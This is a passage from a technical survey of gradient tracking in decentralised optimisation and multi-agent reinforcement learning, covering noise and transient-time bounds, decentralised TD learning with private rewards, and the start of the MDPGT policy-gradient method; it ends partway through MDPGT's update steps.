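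The noise with tracking and the noise without it both grow as $1/(1-\lambda_k)$ when the network mixes slowly. The ratio of the first to the second is $2/(1+\lambda_k)^2$, so tracking doubles the noise for an eigenvalue near 0 and halves it for one near 1.

The halving occurs because later tracker errors cancel the first one. In the earlier example, the noise first makes agent 2's tracker exceed agent 1's by 4, and in later steps the difference is −2, −1, −0.5 and so on. All these differences add up to zero, so the later ones bring the agents back together. Plain averaging relies on mixing alone to do this.

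Negative eigenvalues of $W$ are much worse for tracking. At $\lambda_k=-1/3$, as on the ring of twenty agents, tracking has 4.5 times the noise of plain averaging. As with EXTRA, the remedy is to average $W$ with the identity matrix.

The disagreement noise also depends on the order of operations. Taking the gradient step before averaging in both methods multiplies the plain term by $\lambda_k^2$. If the agents also average each new gradient change before using it, the tracking term is multiplied by $\lambda_k^4$. Tracking then has at most half the disagreement noise of plain averaging for every eigenvalue from 0 to 1, but it needs the second round of communication described earlier.

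Before this was clear, some researchers had suggested that bias correction always helps. Yuan, Alghunaim and colleagues (2019), in *On the Influence of Bias-Correction on Distributed Stochastic Optimization*, disproved that for exact diffusion, the method that sends only one vector per step. For strongly convex objectives and a fixed step size, they bounded the long-run mean squared error by terms of the following order, where $\zeta^2$ is the mean squared local gradient at the optimum:

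$$\begin{aligned}\text{plain: }&\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{n\mu}+\frac{L^2}{\mu^2}\left(\frac{\alpha^2\lambda^2\sigma^2}{1-\lambda}+\frac{\alpha^2\lambda^2\zeta^2}{(1-\lambda)^2}\right),\\ \text{exact diffusion: }&\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{n\mu}+\frac{L^2}{\mu^2}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2}{1-\lambda}.\end{aligned}$$

In plain averaging here, agents take the gradient step before averaging. Plain averaging's network terms vanish when $\lambda=0$, but exact diffusion still has one, partly because the version analysed averages $W$ with the identity matrix. Its agents therefore never average exactly, even when every agent can communicate with every other.

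The simulations followed this pattern. On a grid of 9 agents with a step size of 0.005, exact diffusion and plain averaging had almost the same error. On a grid of 100 agents with the same step size, exact diffusion was clearly better, but the difference disappeared when the step size was cut to 0.0001. On a fully connected network of 30 agents, plain averaging was better.

Yuan and colleagues also ran gradient tracking. On a ring, it performed almost identically to exact diffusion but needed twice the communication, and on a fully connected network it performed worse than plain averaging. The second result can't hold for every version of tracking, because on a fully connected network, agents that step before averaging exactly reproduce a central server, noise included. On the ring, tracking at a step size of 0.006 had the same long-run error as plain averaging at 0.003. The benefit can therefore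 be faster learning at the same final error, which is easy to miss if both methods use the same step size.

### A rough estimate before training

The comparison requires measuring the noise $\sigma^2$ and the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$, both as squared norms over all parameters. If all agents have the same parameters and each computes its gradient on two independent batches, $g_i$ and $g_i'$, half the mean squared distance between the two gradients estimates $\sigma^2$ at that batch size.

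For heterogeneity, the obvious choice is the mean squared deviation of the $g_i$ from their network average $\bar g$. On average, however, this equals $\zeta^2+\frac{n-1}{n}\sigma^2$. Multiplying the deviations from the two batches avoids the problem:

$$\zeta^2\approx\frac1n\sum_i\big\langle g_i-\bar g,\;g_i'-\bar g'\big\rangle.$$

Because the noise in the two batches is independent, it cancels on average. A single estimate can still be negative when the noise is large, so it's worth repeating. The result measures heterogeneity only at the parameters tested and needs checking again later in training.

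From the earlier estimate of how far agents settle from their average, the squared bias under plain averaging is roughly at most $(\alpha\zeta/(1-\lambda))^2$. For a quadratic objective with average curvature $h$, the noise error of a central server is about $\alpha\sigma^2/(2nh)$ when steps are small. The noise will hide most of the gain if

$$\sigma^2\gg\frac{2nh\,\alpha\,\zeta^2}{(1-\lambda)^2}.$$

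In the two-agent example, this estimate makes bias and noise equal at $\sigma\approx5.4$, when the true value is 3.6. Yuan and colleagues derive a similar condition from their bounds, with $L^2/\mu$ in place of $2h$, which gives about 8. Both estimates overstate the bias, so they make tracking look more useful than it is.

For 16 agents with $\alpha=0.01$, $h=1$ and $\zeta=1$, the noise level at which the two errors are equal depends heavily on the network:

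| Network | Spectral gap | $\sigma$ at which noise equals bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.051 | 11 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.131 | 4.3 |
| Complete graph | 1 | 0.57 |

On the ring, tracking could still help when the noise is ten times larger than the heterogeneity, but not if unlike agents alternate around the ring, because that arrangement keeps the bias small. A neural network has no single curvature $h$, so the formula gives an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

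### What the bounds guarantee

The theory covers non-quadratic objectives but assumes independent samples from fixed distributions. In reinforcement learning, successive samples are correlated and the policy affects which states an agent visits.

For smooth, strongly convex objectives, Pu and Nedić proved that the error of stochastic tracking falls geometrically until it reaches a long-run level of order

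$$\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\mu n}+\frac{\alpha^2}{(1-\lambda)^3}\cdot\frac{L^2\sigma^2}{\mu^2}.$$

Both terms contain $\sigma^2$, and neither contains $\zeta^2$. The first is the error a central server would have. The second comes from the network, and it is no larger than the first if $\alpha$ is of order $\mu(1-\lambda)^3/(L^2n)$. On a ring, the spectral gap $1-\lambda$ falls as $1/n^2$, so by this criterion doubling the number of agents would require a step size 128 times smaller. The method can converge with larger steps, and Pu and Nedić suggest starting with them for speed and reducing them later for accuracy.

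If the step size shrinks as $1/k$, where $k$ counts the steps, the squared error also falls as $1/k$. The disagreement among the agents falls faster, as $1/k^2$, so eventually almost all the error is the part that a centralised method would also have. How long this takes depends on the network.

Xin, Khan and Kar (2020), in *An improved convergence analysis for decentralized online stochastic non-convex optimization*, proved a similar result for smooth non-convex objectives. If all agents start from the same parameters $x^0$ and the step size is small enough, the mean squared norm of $\nabla f$ at the agents' parameters over the first $K$ steps is at most

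$$\frac{4(f(x^0)-f^\star)}{\alpha K}+\frac{2\alpha L\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{448\,\alpha^2L^2\lambda^2\sigma^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}+\frac{64\,\alpha^2L^2\lambda^4}{(1-\lambda^2)^3K}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla f_i(x^0)\|^2.$$

The first two terms match those for a central server, up to constants. The third is the effect of noise on disagreement and remains however long the agents train. The fourth is the only term affected by heterogeneity. It depends on the local gradients at the start and fades as $1/K$.

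The constants make this bound useless for choosing a step size. For the ring of 16 agents, the third term is smaller than the second only if $\alpha$ is below about $3\times10^{-7}/L$.

Xin and colleagues tuned each method separately in their experiments. On two networks of 16 agents, tracking eventually matched a central server that used batches of 16. They then trained small neural networks on 100 agents with $\lambda=0.99$, giving each agent images from only one or two of ten classes. Tracking was far ahead of plain averaging on all three image datasets. But they plotted progress against passes through the data, which doesn't account for tracking's doubled communication per step. The test also used very uneven data on a large, sparse network, the setting where the estimate above favours tracking most.

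### Transient times

When noise limits progress, a central server that averages $n$ gradients needs about $1/n$ as many steps as one agent. The network slows a decentralised method at first, and the time the method takes to reach the server's rate is called the transient time.

In the first results for tracking, Xin and colleagues obtained a transient time proportional to $1/(1-\lambda)^6$ for non-convex objectives, compared with $1/(1-\lambda)^4$ for plain averaging. Tracking therefore looked worse on sparse networks, where it did better in experiments. The comparison was less one-sided under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, because the known transient time for plain averaging grew as $\kappa^6$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number, while theirs for tracking grew no faster than $\kappa^{11/8}$.

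The problem was in the proofs. Pu and Nedić's argument first bounds how much noise can accumulate in the trackers' disagreement, which introduces a factor of $1/(1-\lambda)$, and then bounds the effect on the parameters, which adds two more. The small-step calculation above gives only one such factor in total, because the trackers' disagreement barely accumulates noise (each agent subtracts its noise one step after adding it) and the remaining errors partly cancel their own effect on the parameters.

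Koloskova, Lin and Stich, in *An Improved Analysis of Gradient Tracking for Decentralized Machine Learning*, recovered much of the loss in 2021. They used two network parameters, $p=1-\lambda^2$ and $c=1-\min\{\lambda_{\min},0\}^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $W$. For strongly convex objectives, the numbers of steps needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ are, up to logarithmic factors,

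$$\begin{aligned}\text{tracking: }&\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu n\epsilon}+\frac{\sqrt L\,\sigma}{\mu\sqrt p\,c\sqrt\epsilon}+\frac{L}{\mu pc},\\ \text{plain: }&\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu n\epsilon}+\frac{\sqrt L\,(\zeta+\sqrt p\,\sigma)}{\mu p\sqrt\epsilon}+\frac{L}{\mu p}.\end{aligned}$$

If $c$ is close to 1, the only difference is the term with $\zeta$, so tracking does not worsen this bound even when the agents' objectives are the same. With equal weights, $c$ is $8/9$ on a ring and at least $4/5$ on a two-dimensional grid with wrapped edges. It is small only when $W$ has an eigenvalue near −1, which is also when tracking amplifies noise in the small-step formula. Koloskova and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on $c$ is necessary in general.

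The first term is the same for both methods and grows fastest as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Tracking therefore helps little when a user wants very high accuracy from noisy gradients, because most of the steps go into averaging out noise. The heterogeneity term exceeds the first term only when $\epsilon$ is above about $p^2\sigma^4/(Ln^2\zeta^2)$, ignoring constants.

Alghunaim and Yuan improved the results further by analysing tracking, EXTRA and exact diffusion as cases of one algorithm. The last column below omits the constants from each formula and applies it to the ring of 16 agents, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

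| Objective | Method and analysis | Transient time | Ring of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | Plain averaging | $n^3/(1-\lambda)^4$ | $6\times10^8$ |
| Non-convex | Tracking, Xin and colleagues | $n^3/(1-\lambda)^6$ | $2\times10^{11}$ |
| Non-convex | Tracking, Alghunaim and Yuan | $\max\{n^3/(1-\lambda)^2,\;n/(1-\lambda)^{8/3}\}$ | $2\times10^6$ |
| Non-convex | Exact diffusion, Alghunaim and Yuan | $n^3/(1-\lambda)^2$ | $2\times10^6$ |
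| Strongly convex | Plain averaging | $n/(1-\lambda)^2$ | 6,000 |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | Tracking, Xin and colleagues | $n/(1-\lambda)^3$ | 120,000 |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | Tracking, Alghunaim and Yuan | $\max\{n/(1-\lambda),\;1/(1-\lambda)^{4/3}\}$ | 310 |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | Exact diffusion, Alghunaim and Yuan | $n/(1-\lambda)$ | 310 |

The refined analysis reverses the ranking on sparse networks. It requires a symmetric $W$ with no negative eigenvalues, so the ring's Metropolis weights must first be averaged with the identity matrix. This halves the spectral gap, which roughly doubles the refined figures for the Polyak–Łojasiewicz case and quadruples them for the non-convex one, but tracking remains well ahead of plain averaging. *An Enhanced Gradient-Tracking Bound for Distributed Online Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Alghunaim and Yuan, 2023) improved the network dependence again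 for convex objectives on fixed networks.

Several rounds of averaging per gradient step can also shorten the transient time. Alghunaim and Yuan warn that this may not be worthwhile on fast hardware, citing measurements in which one exchange with neighbours took a third to a half as long as an exact average over all machines. At that speed, two or three rounds per step could take longer than averaging exactly.

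These are all upper bounds, so a smaller bound doesn't prove that a method is faster on a given problem. But they remove the main theoretical argument against tracking on sparse networks. They are also consistent with the small-step calculation that noise alone is no reason to avoid tracking there, although noise can hide the benefit.

### Single runs and extreme samples

The results so far concern averages over many runs. Someone who can do only one training run needs to know how likely that run is to go badly, and a bound on the mean provides only a weak guarantee. By Markov's inequality, the error exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$, so the resulting bound for 99.9% of runs is 1,000 times the bound on the mean.

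Armacki and colleagues replaced the factor $1/\delta$ with $\log(1/\delta)$, which is about 7 here. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared gradient norm, averaged over agents and $T$ steps, is of order $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt{nT}$ for non-convex objectives. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the gap in the objective after $T$ steps is of order $\log(1/\delta)/(nT)$. These were the first such guarantees for a decentralised method with bias correction.

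They depend on the strong assumption that large errors from noise are exponentially rare. In the standard version, called sub-Gaussian noise, the chance of an error larger than $s$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-s^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, up to a constant factor. Armacki and colleagues relax this so that the noise can grow with the gradient of the common objective, but they multiply the permitted growth by more than the square of the step size, so little growth is allowed when steps are small.

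Their transient times are again worse than those of plain averaging. In the non-convex case with standard sub-Gaussian noise, the transient time is $n^3/(1-\lambda^2)^8$, against $n^3/(1-\lambda)^4$ for plain averaging under an added bound on heterogeneity. They attribute the difference to the method of proof, which seems likely given what happened to the earlier bounds on the mean.

In a synthetic test, gradient tracking and plain averaging were each run 500 times on a ring of ten agents with different quadratic objectives. The share of runs whose error was still above a fixed threshold fell faster with tracking. Classifiers were then trained on three standard datasets, with 30 agents on a random network and 100 runs per method. Tracking was clearly better on a9a and about equal to plain averaging on ijcnn1 and mushroom, where the agents' data differed much less. The classifier experiments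 also went somewhat beyond the theorem, because minibatch noise need not be sub-Gaussian.

Noise can also be heavy-tailed, with extreme samples common enough to make the variance infinite. The bounds above then don't apply, and a single sample can move an agent far in the wrong direction. Two remedies are normalisation, which fixes the length of each step and keeps only its direction, and momentum, which uses a running average of past gradients to reduce the effect of any one sample. Armacki and colleagues cite a method that adds both to gradient tracking and attains optimal rates on average when the noise has a finite moment of order $p$ between 1 and 2 (this $p$ is unrelated to the network parameter above).

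Even optimal rates are slow when the tails are heavy. The known rate for a central learner is $T^{-2(p-1)/(3p-2)}$. When the variance is finite, this is $T^{-0.5}$, and the agents would need about 100 times as many steps to cut the error tenfold. They would need about 300 times as many at $p=1.5$, where the rate is $T^{-0.4}$, and about 10,000 times as many at $p=1.2$, where it is $T^{-0.25}$.

High-probability guarantees under heavy tails exist for clipped versions of plain averaging, but the analyses assume bounded gradients or use clipping to keep the updates bounded, and they don't show that adding agents speeds up learning. Armacki and colleagues leave the extension of high-probability guarantees to tracking under heavy tails for future work. An agent with occasional extreme gradients therefore has no guarantee yet that any single run with tracking will succeed. Looking at the largest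 gradients in a few hundred batches is a sensible check before relying on a measured $\sigma^2$.

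## Tracking in a shared critic

Policy evaluation is the best-understood use of gradient tracking in reinforcement learning. The agents estimate the value of a fixed policy, defined as the expected discounted sum of their average reward. They all observe the same states, but each receives a private reward. This is the critic's task in the networked actor-critic method of Zhang and colleagues.

### The update with private rewards

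A linear critic predicts $V(s)=\phi(s)^\top x$, where $\phi(s)$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of the state. When the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$, agent $i$ computes its temporal-difference error and a direction $h_i$ in which to move its parameters:

$$\delta_i=r_i+\gamma\,\phi(s')^\top x_i-\phi(s)^\top x_i,\qquad h_i=\delta_i\,\phi(s).$$

Averaged over the states that the policy visits, this direction is $b_i-Ax_i$, with

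$$A=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s)\,(\phi(s)-\gamma\phi(s'))^\top\big],\qquad b_i=\mathbb{E}\big[r_i\,\phi(s)\big].$$

The agents share $A$ and differ only in $b_i$, as in the analysis by Doan and colleagues. An agent learning alone therefore converges to its own fixed point $A^{-1}b_i$, while the team's target is $x^\star=A^{-1}\bar b$, where $\bar b$ is the average of the $b_i$.

For example, a critic with a single feature that equals 1 in every state learns one number. Suppose the environment is quiet half the time and busy the other half. Agent 1 never receives a reward, and agent 2 receives 4 in each busy step. With $\gamma=0.9$, $A$ is 0.1, the private fixed points are 0 and 20, and the common one is 10. Under plain averaging with $\alpha=0.1$, the agents' estimates settle around 9.80 and 10.20 if the weight between the agents is 0.25, and around 8.33 and 11.67 if it is 0.025. The distance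 between the private fixed points doesn't reliably indicate the size of the bias, because a discount factor near 1 moves those points far apart but also weakens each agent's pull towards its own.

Adding the tracker gives

$$x^{+}=Wx+\alpha y,\qquad y^{+}=Wy+h^{+}-h.$$

The term $\alpha y$ has a plus sign because $h_i$ already points in the direction of the update. Agent $i$ computes $h_i^{+}$ from its new parameters and the newest transition, then subtracts the $h_i$ it stored at the previous step. The earlier argument that the mean tracker is correct depends only on the column sums of $W$, so it holds here unchanged.

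### An update that is not a gradient

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the temporal-difference direction is not the gradient of any fixed function. Suppose, for example, that the environment cycles through states 1, 2 and 3, and the critic has a separate parameter for each. Raising the estimate for state 2 raises the update for state 1, because state 2 follows state 1, but raising the estimate for state 1 does not change the update for state 2. If the update were a gradient, these two effects would be equal.

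Gradient descent on a strongly convex function always points at least partly towards the optimum, and the temporal-difference update has the same property on average. If the features are linearly independent and the samples come from the policy under evaluation,

$$(x-x^\star)^\top A\,(x-x^\star)\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,\omega\,\|x-x^\star\|^2,$$

where $\omega$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top]$. The factor $(1-\gamma)\omega$ replaces the curvature $\mu$ in the convergence proofs. With no objective to measure, analyses follow the distance to $x^\star$ instead, as *On the Convergence of Consensus Algorithms with Markovian Noise and Gradient Bias* (2020) does for plain averaging. If the samples come from another policy, the inequality can fail. A central learner can then diverge, and tracking is no protection against that.

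### Correlated samples

The other difference from ordinary optimisation is that each state depends on the previous one. An agent in a busy state will probably sample another busy state next, so its next update direction is biased towards the values of busy states. The whole team shares this bias, unlike the independent noise considered so far.

Because the agents see the same transition, the average of their directions is

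$$\bar h=\big(\bar r+\gamma\,\phi(s')^\top\bar x-\phi(s)^\top\bar x\big)\,\phi(s).$$

This is exactly the step a single learner would take if it received the average reward. The network average therefore follows the same path with plain averaging, with tracking or with no communication, as long as the samples and the starting point are the same. Tracking can only bring the individual critics closer to that average, not make the average more accurate.

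Subtracting $\bar h$ from $h_i$ leaves

$$h_i-\bar h=(r_i-\bar r)\,\phi(s)-\phi(s)\,\big(\phi(s)-\gamma\phi(s')\big)^\top(x_i-\bar x).$$

If the agents start with the same critic parameters and always earn equal rewards, their parameters stay equal. Otherwise, their disagreement is proportional to the reward differences, with or without a tracker. Tracking removes the steady part of $(r_i-\bar r)\phi(s)$ but not the part that changes from step to step. It would remove the disagreement completely if agent 2 earned 2 in every step, but some remains because agent 2 earns either 4 or 0.

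The table shows the long-run mean squared errors for the example with $\alpha=0.1$. The shared error is the error of the network average, and the other columns show how far each agent is from that average. In the correlated rows, the environment switches between quiet and busy with probability 0.01 per step.

| Weight between agents | Samples | Shared error | Disagreement, plain | Disagreement, tracking |
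|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Independent | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| 0.25 | Correlated | 33 | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| 0.025 | Independent | 0.50 | 2.86 | 0.049 |
| 0.025 | Correlated | 33 | 4.87 | 0.37 |

On the well-connected pair, correlation helps the tracker because successive directions are nearly equal while the state stays the same, so the agents have time to average away what is left of the last change. But correlation also makes the shared error much larger, because the critic drifts towards 20 in busy spells and towards 0 in quiet ones. A smaller step size or a feature that separates the two states would reduce this drift.

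Tracking helps most on the poorly connected pair with independent samples, where it cuts the total error, averaged over the two agents, from 3.37 to 0.55. On the same pair with correlated samples, it lowers the total by only about 12%. On the well-connected pair, it lowers the total by 7% with independent samples and 0.2% with correlated ones.

### Decentralised TD tracking

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized TD Tracking with Linear Function Approximation and its Finite-Time Analysis*, analysed the tracked update above. They assumed bounded rewards, linearly independent features, a connected network with two-way links, and a $W$ whose rows and columns sum to one. With a small enough fixed step size, they proved that

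$$\max\Big\{\mathbb{E}\|\bar x-x^\star\|^2,\;\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}\|x_i-\bar x\|^2\Big\}\le c_0\,\rho^t+c_1\,\alpha$$

after $t$ steps, for some $\rho<1$. The same form holds for independent and for correlated samples, with different constants.

To handle correlated samples, Wang and colleagues used the fact that, from any starting state, the probabilities of later states approach their long-run values geometrically. The bias of a single direction may be large, but the bias of an average over $T$ consecutive directions shrinks as $T$ grows. They therefore measured progress over blocks of $T$ steps, with $T$ large enough for the correct part of the update to outweigh the bias.

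The constant $c_1$ depends on the largest possible reward and the size of $x^\star$, but not on the differences between the agents' rewards. Those differences can still matter, but the bound covers the shared error and the disagreement together, so it must allow for errors that remain even when all rewards are equal. The bound is also loose for the disagreement, which falls with the square of the step size when steps are small, rather than in proportion to it.

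Their experiment included plain averaging as a control. It used 100 agents on a random network, with 100 states, 10 features and a step size of 0.3. Both methods reached the same fixed point, as expected when agents share their states. Tracking reduced the disagreement by several orders of magnitude, and its temporal-difference error fell faster. Both methods ran for the same number of steps, although tracking sends twice as much data per step.

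Wang and colleagues also claimed that their bound on the final error was $n$ times better than earlier ones for plain averaging. One earlier bound is in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019), the first finite-sample analysis of the fully decentralised method with correlated samples. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Decentralized TD Tracking* (2020), one reviewer could not find the factor of $n$ in the earlier papers, while another accepted the claim. The claim concerns upper bounds. The true error of the network average cannot differ by a factor of $n$, because the average takes the same path under both methods.

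The algorithm starts the trackers at zero and, like Khan's, also sets the stored starting directions to zero, so the mean tracker is right from the first correction on. Reviewers also objected that the algorithm could not work as stated because the trackers start at zero. That would be correct if the agents then subtracted their actual starting directions instead of the stored zeros.

Lin and Ling (2021) studied the same combination in *Decentralized TD(0) With Gradient Tracking*. *MDPGT* (Jiang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares several methods and lists theirs among those without a linear speed-up, meaning that $n$ agents do not learn $n$ times faster. No method can guarantee a linear speed-up when agents share states, because it may be that only one agent receives rewards and affects the environment. The other agents then have nothing to contribute, and the problem is as hard as it would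 be for one agent.

### Averaging once at the end

If the network average is already as good as a central learner, the agents could learn separately and average their parameters once, after the last step. Liu and Olshevsky (2021), in *Distributed TD(0) with Almost No Communication*, analysed this scheme for independent samples. For shared states and a fixed step size of at most $(1-\gamma)/8$, they proved that

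$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar x-x^\star\|^2\le e^{-\alpha(1-\gamma)\omega T}\,\|\bar x^0-x^\star\|^2+\frac{2\alpha\bar\sigma^2}{(1-\gamma)\,\omega}$$

after $T$ steps, where $\bar x^0$ is the starting average and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the mean squared temporal-difference error at $x^\star$, computed with the average reward. This matches the best known bound for a central learner up to constants. It contains neither the number of agents nor the spectral gap, and it has no term for reward differences.

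The final average takes few messages. On the ring of 16 agents, reducing the disagreement by a factor of 1,000 takes about 130 rounds, regardless of how many learning steps came before. Plain averaging and tracking need one round per learning step.

Liu and Olshevsky compared their method with plain averaging and with the tracking method of Wang and colleagues, using 100 agents on standard control problems and a grid world. The three methods had nearly identical temporal-difference errors. However, each agent had its own copy of the same environment, with the same reward function, so there were no reward differences for a tracker to correct. Testing the shared-state result would require agents whose private rewards differ.

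*Tighter Analysis for Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Method* (2024) improves the theory of plain averaging. When agents share states, the problem closely resembles one in which they all have the same data, even though their rewards are private. The known disadvantage of plain averaging is therefore smaller here than general bounds for heterogeneous objectives suggest.

If the goal is only to evaluate a fixed policy, averaging the critics at the end is the natural choice. This does not help in an actor-critic method, where each agent uses its own critic throughout training, so the critic's bias towards that agent's rewards matters. Tracking can still be useful in actor-critic methods if the network is poorly connected.

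### Learning from a fixed batch

A fixed batch of recorded transitions avoids both departures from ordinary optimisation, because it defines an objective that stays the same throughout training. Wai, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Double Averaging Primal-Dual Optimization*, used a batch of $M$ transitions and gave agent $i$ the objective

$$f_i(x)=\tfrac12\,(\hat Ax-\hat b_i)^\top\hat C^{-1}(\hat Ax-\hat b_i),$$

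plus an optional penalty on large parameters. Here $\hat A$ and $\hat b_i$ are batch averages of the quantities above, and $\hat C$ is the batch average of $\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top$. The gradient multiplies several averages together, so one transition is not enough to estimate it without bias. Wai and colleagues solved this by rewriting the objective as

$$f_i(x)=\max_{z_i}\Big\{z_i^\top(\hat Ax-\hat b_i)-\tfrac12\,z_i^\top\hat C\,z_i\Big\}.$$

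Every term is now a simple average over transitions. The agents agree on $x$, while each keeps its own $z_i$, which it never sends. At every step they all pick the same transition $p$ from the batch, and agent $i$ updates its tracker by

$$y_i^{+}=\sum_jw_{ij}\,y_j+\frac1M\big(\text{new gradient on }p-\text{last stored gradient on }p\big).$$

The mean tracker then averages over the agents and over all the transitions they have visited, which is the double averaging in the paper's title. The noise disappears as the parameters settle, because the stored gradients become accurate. But every agent has to store two gradients per transition, which came to three million numbers per agent in the experiment, with 5,000 transitions and 300 features.

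Wai and colleagues proved that all agents converge linearly to the exact optimum for the batch if $\hat A$ and $\hat C$ have full rank and every transition comes up at least once in any $M$ steps. The final error therefore doesn't depend on reward differences, though it still includes the error from having only $M$ transitions. The guaranteed convergence is extremely slow for large batches, because the time to reduce the error by a fixed factor grows as $M^3$, and $M^3$ is about $10^{11}$ in the experiment.

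In practice the method was much faster. The experiment used transitions from the mountain-car control problem, with the rewards split at random among ten agents, and compared the method with three centralised ones. With the penalty on large parameters, it was about as fast as SAGA, a centralised method that also stores old gradients. Without the penalty, it was slower than SAGA but faster than the other two. The comparison did not include plain averaging, so it doesn't measure what the tracker contributed.

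A simpler method also works when $d$ is moderate. Every agent sees all the states, so it can compute $\hat A$ and $\hat C$ itself and lacks only the average of the vectors $\hat b_i$. On a well-connected network, the agents can average those vectors in a few dozen rounds of messages, and each can then solve the remaining problem alone. However, each agent's first message contains $\hat b_i$ itself, which reveals a summary of that agent's private rewards.

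Fitted Q-iteration also splits the problem into rounds with fixed objectives. In each round, the agents hold their current value estimates constant, use them to compute a target for each recorded transition, and fit new parameters to these targets by regression. Tracking can therefore remove the bias within a round, as in ordinary optimisation, although stopping the regression early leaves some disagreement for the next round. Jiang and colleagues report that a 2021 version by Zhang and colleagues, which uses gradient tracking, needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples to reach an error of $\epsilon$. They note that its assumption that sample paths are stationary may be unrealistic.

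### Weaker network assumptions and divided states

Recent work has relaxed the conditions on the network. Lim and Lee (2025), in *A Primal-dual Perspective for Distributed TD-learning*, replaced the mixing matrix and the tracker with a running total of disagreement, $v_i$, which plays the same role as in EXTRA and exact diffusion:

$$\begin{aligned}x_i^{+}&=x_i+\alpha\Big(h_i-\eta\sum_{j}(x_i-x_j)-\eta\sum_{j}(v_i-v_j)\Big),\\ v_i^{+}&=v_i+\alpha\eta\sum_{j}(x_i-x_j).\end{aligned}$$

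The sums run over agent $i$'s neighbours, and $\eta$ sets the strength of mixing. The agents still send two vectors per step, but they don't have to construct weights whose columns sum to one. Also, $v_i$ can start at any value without the lasting bias that a wrong start would cause in a tracker.

Lim and Lee proved convergence for both independent and correlated samples. With a fixed step size, the error falls geometrically to a level of order $\alpha$. With independent samples and step sizes that shrink as $1/k$, the error falls as $1/k$. Their bounds, like those of Wang and colleagues, contain the largest reward, so they don't isolate the effect of reward differences.

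All these methods assume that every agent can evaluate the full temporal-difference error. *Core-Halo Decomposition* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents divide the states among themselves instead. Suppose agent 1 owns a state that gives no reward and always leads to a state owned by agent 2, and that second state has a value of 10. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first state is worth 9. If agent 1 cannot read agent 2's estimate and treats the missing value as zero, it learns a value of 0. Smaller steps, more samples and more averaging do not help, because agent 1 is solving the wrong equation, and a tracker would average the same wrong updates.

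Sun and colleagues proved that strict division is exact only if no action leads from one agent's states to another's. To fix this, they let each agent update the estimates for its own states and also read those for any state that can follow them. In a grid world divided into equal squares, their lower bound on the error from strict division never falls as the number of squares increases, because more moves cross a boundary.

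## Tracking policy gradients

In policy evaluation, the policy stays fixed while the critic learns. When agents learn the policy, each update changes the actions they take and so the data they collect next. Old and new gradients are therefore estimated from different data distributions, which complicates any method that subtracts one from the other.

### Data that change with the policy

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions once per episode, and the first earns a reward of 1 while the second earns nothing. The policy picks the first action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The expected return is $p$, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $p(1-p)$. An episode with the first action gives a gradient estimate of $1-p$, and an episode with the second gives 0.

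An update raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6, so the true gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.24, a change of −0.01. The agent can estimate this change in three ways:

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One episode from each policy | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| One new episode for both gradients | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| One new episode, with the old gradient reweighted | −0.01 | 0.008 |

Estimates from separate episodes are right on average but very noisy, and the noise remains however small the policy change is. Reusing the new episode cancels most of the noise, as reusing a batch does in supervised learning. But the old policy would have chosen the first action less often, so the estimate is six times too large. An importance weight corrects this. It is the probability of the observed actions under the old policy divided by their probability under the new one, here 0.5/0.6 for the first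 action.

Gradient tracking alone doesn't need the weight. The agent subtracts its stored gradient, which was computed from the old policy's own data, so the mean tracker still equals the mean of the latest sampled gradients. The agent needs the weight when it also reduces noise by comparing both policies on the same episode.

Longer episodes make both the gradients and the weights noisier. The simplest policy-gradient estimate, REINFORCE, multiplies the whole return by the sum of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the episode. If a coin-flip policy earns a reward of 1 per step whichever action it picks, the true gradient is zero, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 177 over 50 steps and about 5,600 over 500. Subtracting a baseline, such as a critic's prediction of the return, removes all of this noise here and part of it in general.

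A baseline doesn't help with the importance weights. The weight for an episode is the product of the weights for its steps, so its variance can grow exponentially with the episode's length. If the agent makes the same two-way choice at every step, the variance is:

| Change in $p$ | 50 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 6.7 | 3,500 | $7\times10^8$ |

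Reusing episodes therefore works only if the policy changes little between updates.

### MDPGT line by line

MDPGT, the method of Jiang and colleagues, combines reweighted episodes with a tracker. Each agent has parameters $x_i$, a tracker $y_i$ and a running gradient estimate $u_i$, and it remembers its previous parameters $x_i^-$. In each step, agent $i$ does the following:

1. It runs one episode with its current policy and computes the sampled gradient $g_i(x_i)$.
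2. On the same episode, it computes the gradient at its old parameters, $g_i(x_i^-)$, and the importance weight $\omega_i$.
3. It updates its gradient estimate to $u_i^+=g_i(x_i)+(1-\beta)\big(u_i-\omega_i\,g_i(x_i^-)\big)$.
4. It updates its tracker to $y_i^+=\sum_jw_{ij}\,y_j+u_i^+-u_i$.
5. It updates its parameters to $x_i^+=\sum_jw_{ij}\,(x_j+\alpha y_j^+)$.

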